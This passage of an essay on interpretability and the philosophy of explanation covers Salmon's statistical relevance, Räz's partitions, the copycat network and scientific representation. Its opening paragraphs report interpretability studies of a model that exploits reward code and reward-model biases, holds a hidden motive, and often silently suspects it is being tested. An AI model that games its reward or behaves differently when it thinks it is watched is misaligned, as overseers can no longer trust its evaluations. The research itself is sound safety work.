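In another experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the resulting difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random direction, which they interpret as a change in the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result shows the state affects the choice, but that a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers could respond to steering in the same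 way.

The same dispute applies to using NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. This suspicion appeared in the NLA texts for 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate fell when the researchers steered the model away from representations of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

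An NLA did help the agent investigating the model with the hidden motive to identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour without access to its training data. The NLA's texts described the behaviour as exploiting known reward-model biases. But the researchers had initialised the NLA as a copy of the investigated model, so some of the text could have come from knowledge of those biases already in the verbalizer's weights and not from the activation. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model, which is evidence that the activation mattered too.

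## Can a representation be an explanation?

A text can identify a network's activation without explaining what the network does with it. Even a text that did explain this would not explain why the data are as they are. Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict from patients' records who will recover quickly from a strep infection. If a patient recovered because of penicillin, the penicillin explains the recovery but not the network's prediction, which may have come from something else in the record, such as the patient's ward.

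In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) calls an interpretation model-directed if it aims to show how a network reaches its output, and world-directed if it aims to show how things are related outside the network. Duede warns that researchers easily slide from one to the other. Probing, erasing and swapping activations are model-directed. The philosopher Tim Räz has nevertheless argued that trained networks can explain the data, in a weak sense, because of how they group their inputs.

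### Explanation by relevance

Räz starts from Wesley Salmon's theory of explanation. Carl Hempel's account, then the standard one, treated an explanation as an argument showing that an event was to be expected. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) gave examples of such arguments that explain nothing. In one, a man avoids pregnancy because he regularly takes his wife's birth control pills, and every man who does so avoids pregnancy. In another, someone recovers from a cold within a week because they took vitamin C, and almost everyone who takes vitamin C recovers within a week. The premises may be true and the conclusions may follow, but the pills and the vitamin make no difference to the outcome.

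Salmon therefore based explanation on relevance. Within a population A, an attribute C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A). A homogeneous partition divides the population into cells so that B has a different probability in each cell, and dividing any cell further would not change the probability of B within it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates Salmon's account of explanation with strep patients, who differ in whether they receive penicillin and whether their strain is resistant to it. Penicillin helps only patients without a resistant strain, so the four combinations form two cells, treated patients without a resistant strain and everyone else. Suppose 72% of patients are in the first cell, and 90% of them recover quickly, compared with 40% of those in the second. The overall rate of quick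 recovery is then 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.76. Salmon's explanation of one patient's quick recovery consists of this overall rate, the two cells with their rates, and the cell the patient belongs to.

The explanation does not have to make the outcome likely. If an untreated patient recovers quickly, the explanation is that the patient belongs to a cell with a 40% rate of quick recovery. The same information explains why another untreated patient did not. Salmon accepted this consequence. However, the explanation must not contain an irrelevant division. If we also split each cell by whether the patient took vitamin C, we could predict recovery just as well, but the partition would no longer be homogeneous, because some cells would have equal rates.

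### From partitions to networks

The connection Räz makes in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (2022) can be set out in four steps:

1. A homogeneous partition is equivalent to a minimal sufficient statistic, which is what earlier sections called a minimal sufficient representation.
2. Such a partition explains an outcome in a weak, non-causal sense, by separating the differences that matter to its probability from those that don't.
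3. According to the information bottleneck theory, trained networks approximately solve a relaxed version of the problem of finding a minimal sufficient statistic.
4. Trained networks therefore provide approximate statistical explanations of their labels.

Räz concludes that the insight they give is limited.

The proof of the equivalence is short when there are finitely many inputs. Two inputs x and x′ go in the same cell exactly when P(y | x) = P(y | x′) for every label y. This is the only homogeneous partition. In any other partition, either some cell contains inputs with different label probabilities, so we could divide it further in a relevant way, or two cells have the same probabilities, which breaks the rule that cells must differ.

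The partition is sufficient, because knowing an input's cell gives the same label probabilities as knowing the input. It is also minimal. If T is any other sufficient representation and T(x) = T(x′), then sufficiency gives P(y | x) = P(y | T(x)) = P(y | T(x′)) = P(y | x′). Since x and x′ have the same label probabilities, they belong to the same cell, so the cell is a function of T. Any other minimal sufficient representation is also a function of the cell, so the two differ only in how they name the cells.

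Much of this was known two decades earlier. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) stated that Salmon's partition is the minimal sufficient one whenever a nontrivial sufficient partition exists, and promised to publish the proof elsewhere. They also equated this partition with the bottleneck's solution as β, the weight given to each bit about the label, grows without limit. They said it also matches their own "causal states", which group inputs by the probabilities they give to an output. Despite their name, causal states are defined using only conditional probabilities. Räz added a proof and applied the result to deep networks, which Tishby and Zaslavsky had first used the bottleneck to study in 2015.

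Shalizi and Crutchfield also pointed out that an exact partition keeps all the information about the output, while the bottleneck generally loses some of it, which matters for Räz's third step. The bottleneck trades away 1/β bits about the output to save one bit about the input. They called both the choice of β and the use of a linear trade-off ad hoc. They recommended the bottleneck for compressing data and the exact partition for representing the structure of a natural process.

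### Relevance without causes

The philosopher James Woodward objects that statistical relevance is not causal relevance. For example, some of the chest X-rays in the earlier discussion of PubMedCLIP have text printed on them. If that text appears more often on scans from COVID patients, and still helps predict COVID when the rest of the image is known, a homogeneous partition has to separate scans by their text, even though the text did not cause anyone's illness.

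Suppose a variable B causes both A and C. Then A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same pattern appears if A causes B and B causes C. Statistical relevance cannot distinguish these two causal structures, even with more data, although changing A would affect C only in the second. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms and relied instead on physical processes that can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball stays there as the ball flies, whereas a change to the edge of a moving shadow disappears unless someone keeps producing it.

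Räz replies with a weaker claim, and calls the resulting notion of explanation "subcausal". A subcausal explanation doesn't have to identify causes, which answers the objection but gives up most of what a doctor or a scientist wants from an explanation. The partition shows which differences between patients go with different rates of recovery, but not what would happen if the hospital changed the treatment.

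Other philosophers treat relevance as only part of what makes an explanation powerful. *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power* (2023) assumes that a causal explanation is more powerful the more of the effect's causal history it cites, and the more predictable the cause makes the effect. It proves that only one family of measures satisfies both conditions. On such a measure, a partition that includes no causal history would lack some explanatory power, however well it predicted.

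### Too few cells or too many

A homogeneous partition may also be uninformative for reasons unrelated to causes. In most image collections, the picture determines the label, so every picture of a circle has probability 1 of the label "circle" and they all go into one cell. The minimal sufficient statistic is then equivalent to the label. Salmon's explanation of why a picture has the label "circle" would be that it belongs to the group of pictures that always have that label. This is true, but we learn nothing from it about what the pictures have in common.

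If the labels are noisy, the partition can instead have as many cells as there are patients. This happens when no two patients have exactly the same chance of recovery, because each distinct probability needs its own cell. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, acknowledges that minimal sufficient statistics compress the data usefully only for a very particular kind of distribution, which most real data sets do not have. This is why the bottleneck is used as a relaxed version of them.

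Suppose two equally common inputs have label probabilities of 0.80 and 0.82. Salmon's criterion puts them in separate cells. Considering these two inputs alone, merging them saves 1 bit of information about the input and loses about 0.0005 bits about the label, so the bottleneck merges them unless β is above about 2,100. Merging gives fewer cells, but they are no longer homogeneous and depend on β as well as the data.

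They also come to depend on how common each input is. Woodward (1987), in *On an Information-Theoretic Model of Explanation*, criticised James Greeno's earlier proposal to measure a theory's explanatory power by the information that the explaining variables carry about the outcome. Woodward argued that explanatory power should not depend on how often the initial conditions occur. In the strep example, knowing a patient's cell gives 0.19 bits of information about quick recovery. At a hospital where 99% of patients receive penicillin and have a strain it can treat, it gives only 0.01 bits, although penicillin works just as well there.

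The exact partition does not have this problem, because the two cells are the same at both hospitals. But the bottleneck weights each distinction by the information it carries, so it could keep the cells separate for one hospital's patients and merge them for the other's. The step that makes Räz's argument applicable to real networks therefore also makes it more vulnerable to this objection.

### Hidden layers and outputs

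The third step also requires trained layers to be at least roughly minimal, but the evidence from earlier sections suggests they are not. The compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured was not a loss of information about the input. Probes can read colour from shape classifiers, and verb tense from networks whose task did not involve tense. In the experiment that merged ten image classes into five pairs, the original classes stayed distinct even after the usual measures showed collapse.

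One could reply that a partition does not have to be in a hidden layer. If a network gives the correct probability for every label, its output determines the homogeneous partition, since two inputs belong to the same cell exactly when their outputs match. This makes the third step much easier to defend for accurate networks. But any other predictor with the same outputs, such as a very large lookup table, would provide the same partition and therefore the same explanation, so the network's internal representation would contribute nothing to it.

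A hidden layer could contribute to an explanation if it showed which properties of the inputs place them in a cell, for example that the circles are the pictures with no corners. Salmon's criterion does not require this, and mutual information cannot measure it, because neither depends on how a representation describes its cells. Räz's modest conclusion is therefore right about the argument as it stands.

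### What a perfect autoencoder explains

The same criterion applies to networks trained without labels if we replace the label with whatever the network has to output, which for an autoencoder is the input. Two inputs belong in the same cell only if every possible target has the same probability given either one. Since each input is its own target, every distinct input needs its own cell. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the input itself, up to a one-to-one relabelling.

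In the small set of red and blue circles and squares, a perfect autoencoder separates all four kinds of image. Like any full copy, this partition is sufficient for a shape label but not minimal, so it is not homogeneous for shape. Red and blue circles are in different cells although they have the same label, and colour is as irrelevant to that label as vitamin C was to the cold. Explaining the label in Salmon's sense would require merging the cells with the same label, and the code alone does not show which cells those are.

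An autoencoder with a short code does merge inputs, but it does so to reduce reconstruction error. In the earlier example of a white square on a large background, the best one-bit code grouped images by background brightness. The square was equally likely to be on the left or the right in both groups, so the code lost the information needed for the label "left or right" and had no value as an explanation of it.

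Other label-free targets give other partitions. If the network has to predict a second view with a random colour, red and blue circles give the same probabilities, so the homogeneous partition is by shape. This matches the partition for the shape label because whoever designed the views had already decided that colour should not matter.

For a network that predicts a sequence, histories can be grouped into Shalizi and Crutchfield's causal states, where two histories share a state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. In the earlier source that prints two random digits and then whether they differ, the histories "0" and "1" are therefore in different causal states, but they would be grouped together if the target were only the next digit. These partitions describe how the source behaves, not why, but they can reveal more about the data than a partition that puts each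 input in its own group.

### The copycat network

Sufficiency causes a similar problem when we ask what a network computes. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) studies networks that combine uncertain cues. Orhan and Ma (2017) had suggested that such networks learn to represent the posterior, the probability of each possible state of the world given the cues.

For example, suppose two cues with normally distributed errors place an object at positions 2 and 6, with reliabilities of 3 and 1 (reliability is 1 divided by the variance of the error). If nothing was known about the position beforehand, the best estimate is (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3, with a combined reliability of 4. These two numbers specify the whole posterior. If a third cue places the object at 9 with a reliability of 2, the new estimate is (4 × 3 + 2 × 9)/6 = 5, the same as combining all three cues at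 once. Two cues that both place the object at 3, each with a reliability of 2, would give the same posterior as the original two cues. A layer that represented only the posterior would not distinguish between these two pairs.

Orhan and Ma trained a network on two cues, froze it and connected its hidden layer to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three optimally, which seemed to show that the frozen layer represented the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer just copies the two cues, would do equally well. The cues determine the posterior, so a later part of the network can calculate it from the copy. They use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding that a layer has performed a computation because a decoder can recover the result from it.

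Their test, the functional information bottleneck, therefore also requires the representation to be minimal. It uses one probe to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to recover the original inputs. If the layer represents only the posterior, the first probe should succeed and the second should do badly. They compared trained networks with a copycat and with a benchmark layer built to encode only the posterior.

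In two tasks, networks with 200 hidden units received the activities of two groups of 50 simulated neurons. The networks had to estimate either one stimulus that drove both groups or the sum of two separate stimuli. After training, probes could read the posterior reasonably well, but in most conditions they could also recover the inputs about as well from these networks as from the copycat. The clearest exception was networks that had to generalise to signal strengths outside the training range. These lost information about the inputs during training, but also lost part of the posterior. They behaved like a model that estimates the stimulus correctly but assumes the same uncertainty on every trial.

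In the third task, a recurrent network tracked a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements. It kept more information about past measurements than the optimal method needs, even though its 13 hidden units were too few to store the whole sequence and it lost information about older measurements. During training, the posterior became harder to read from the network, and the network compressed its inputs less. Networks with only five hidden units still performed well, but they did not encode uncertainty better than the copycat.

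These results are evidence against the claim that ordinary training generally produces representations of probabilities. But they come from small networks and simple tasks, which Kalburge and Lengyel chose so that they could calculate the true posterior. The finding that inputs are recoverable is firmer evidence than a failure to recover them would have been, because a probe can fail just by being too weak.

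### Minimality and intervention together

Minimality rules out the copycat, but it doesn't show that a layer affects the output. Suppose a hidden layer encodes the posterior and nothing else, while the network computes its output from a separate copy of the cues that bypasses the layer. The layer would pass both of Kalburge and Lengyel's tests without affecting the output. Changing the layer's activations would reveal this, because the output would stay the same.

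Interventions alone do not rule out the copycat either. If we replace its hidden activations with those for another pair of cues, the output changes to the best estimate for that pair, just as it would if the layer held the posterior. If we replace the activations for cues at 2 and 6 with those for two cues at 3, using the reliabilities above, the output stays at 3 in both networks. Swapping the whole layer therefore tests whether later layers depend on it, but not whether the network has already combined the cues there.

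Passing both tests would be good evidence that a layer holds the posterior and little else, and that the layer affects the output in the expected way. But requiring both is too strict as a general standard. A shape classifier that retains some colour information fails the minimality test even if it uses shape exactly as we think. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker kind of representation, in which the layer may keep other information as long as a linear readout can extract the posterior and ignore the rest. They note that keeping the other information may be sensible if the demands of an agent's future tasks are uncertain.

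The copycat can meet the weaker standard. When both groups of neurons respond to the same stimulus, the logarithm of the posterior is a linear function of the inputs, so a linear probe can read it from an exact copy of them. In the task with two separate stimuli, the trained network's code was more linear than the copycat's, but its gap between linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks. Before crediting a layer with a computation, researchers should therefore check that the result is easier to read from that layer than from the inputs or an untrained layer, and then intervene on the part of the layer that carries the result. As the dispute over GPT-2 showed, they should also check that the intervention hasn't activated a path the network does not normally use.

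### Naming what a layer represents

Even after all these tests, someone has to say in words what the layer represents. Räz, in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning. Most methods identify a concept from part of its extension, such as the images that activate a unit most strongly, which is not enough to determine its meaning. For example, among closed shapes with straight sides, "has three corners" and "has three sides" apply to the same figures, so a unit that responds to triangles could be detecting either property.

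Network dissection, one of the methods Räz examines, compares the image regions that activate a unit with regions that an automatic tool has labelled. In a network trained to recognise scenes, it found a unit for airplanes, which helps the network recognise both airfields and hangars. The method can only choose from the tool's labels, which may not include the right concept. Looking at the regions directly doesn't establish which concept the unit represents, because an airplane is also a tube with wings. Another method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), lets users define a concept with their own examples and counterexamples. TCAV doesn't need a fixed list of labels, but it still defines a concept by its extension (the things it applies to) and finds only what a linear classifier can separate.

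Räz does not conclude that networks lack concepts. If the same feature helps a network recognise several classes, as fur does for cats and dogs, that is some evidence that the network has learned how concepts are connected. Räz recommends applying several imperfect methods to the same network, because agreement between them is better evidence than any one result, provided they don't share a weakness.

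A deeper difficulty is that the meaning of one part of a representation may depend on the others. Räz illustrates this with research on colour words by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who found that languages divide up colours in ways that closely match partitions derived from the information bottleneck. When the number of colour words changes, the whole partition changes, including the boundaries of colours that already had a name. If a layer's concepts compete for space in the same way, researchers who interpret its units one at a time may misdescribe all of them. Räz presents this as an analogy, and the evidence for it in networks is still limited.

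Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more cautious about attributing concepts to networks. Boge adopts a modest view of concepts, on which an animal has them if it can combine its representations systematically and apply them to things that are not in front of it. Networks, Boge argues, develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that give them some of the abilities that concepts give people but fail in ways that show they are not concepts.

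Such a proxy may also track something real for which people have no concept. The horse Clever Hans relied on cues from its owner, whereas Boge's "actually smart Hans" succeeds by finding a general pattern that no human can recognise. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote that AlphaFold had made protein structures easier to predict without directly improving our understanding of how sequence relates to structure. Researchers could therefore be unable to say what a network's groups are, even if it grouped its inputs exactly as Salmon requires and passed every intervention test.

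### Models of the world

Whether a network's representation can explain the world also depends on what "representation" means. Duede distinguishes a functional sense, in which an activation pattern is a representation because of its effects on behaviour, from a relational sense, in which a model represents its target because its parts correspond to parts of the target. Networks obviously contain representations in the functional sense. Duede argues that a network also represents its target in the relational sense, since people interpret its inputs and outputs as measurements of something. But there is no good general reason to think that its hidden units correspond to anything in the target, so it is at most a highly idealised model.

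One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms. Its developers found that the first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that this assumes what it needs to prove, because each layer transforms the layer before it. A layer may preserve a lot of information about the elements without representing them, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a picture of the painting, even if it preserves a lot of information about the orchard.

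This criticism is strongest against conclusions drawn from activation patterns or from maps of which pixels matter, the kinds of evidence Duede mainly discusses. Replacing a model's representation of Texas with that of California and getting the answer Sacramento is better evidence that an internal state stands for a place. But this result explains the model's answer, and no study of the network would reveal why Sacramento is the capital of California.

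Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, makes the same point about probes and activation patching in general. These methods may show that a network uses information about some feature of the world, but scientists need a model whose parts they can interpret and reason with to draw conclusions about that world. With a generic network, they usually just run the calculation and accept the result, which is not enough on most accounts of scientific representation.

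In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) asks what it would take for a network's prediction of an event to let someone understand why the event happened. The person would need an explanation that is at least roughly correct, good reasons to accept it, and the ability to draw conclusions from it, including about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. The explanation has to be an argument that contains no irrelevant information and also includes something such as a law, a cause or a mechanism.

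A network's prediction can always be written as an argument whose premises are the input values and the network's function, and whose conclusion is the output values. But nobody can tell from this argument whether the function contains a law or just reflects correlations. Beisbart adds that finding an explanatory variable inside the network isn't sufficient, because the network must also use it for the prediction. Intervention is therefore necessary for a world-directed explanation too, though not sufficient.

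Beisbart rejects Salmon's account because it does not treat explanations as arguments. Salmon did not treat them as arguments because irrelevant premises ruin an explanation but do no harm to an argument. Beisbart meets that concern by banning irrelevant information, while still treating explanations as arguments. The more serious problem for Räz's case is that a homogeneous partition need not contain a law, a cause or a mechanism, so it would fail Beisbart's test even if rewritten as an argument.

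Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the motions of bodies in the solar system, then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it using a method that searches for simple formulas. They had designed the network so that some parts represented forces between pairs of bodies, and they had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart, whose scepticism the study might seem to contradict, calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The network supplied the form of the force law, which is a real result, but scientists could recognise it as an explanation only because they had supplied the framework.

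Networks can also contribute to explanations less directly. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) trained a different kind of machine-learning model, a random forest, to predict changes in global temperature. It reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences on the climate. If the model is accurate enough, this result is evidence that human activity caused at least part of the warming. Beisbart accepts such uses because the scientists provide the explanation and use the model as a source of evidence.

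Kieval takes a more favourable view of knowledge that scientists build into a network, arguing that such design choices give them some reason to think the network has learned real structure in its target, even if they cannot interpret its activations. Kieval calls these choices a form of "indirect characterization". AlphaFold2's design, for example, includes a constraint based on the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined, so three parts of a protein can't be 3, 4 and 9 units apart.

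Beisbart and Kieval can both be right, because we can trust a network's conclusions about proteins without understanding why proteins fold as they do. A constraint on distances makes the predictions more credible by ruling out impossible shapes, but it does not identify what in a particular amino-acid sequence produces its shape.
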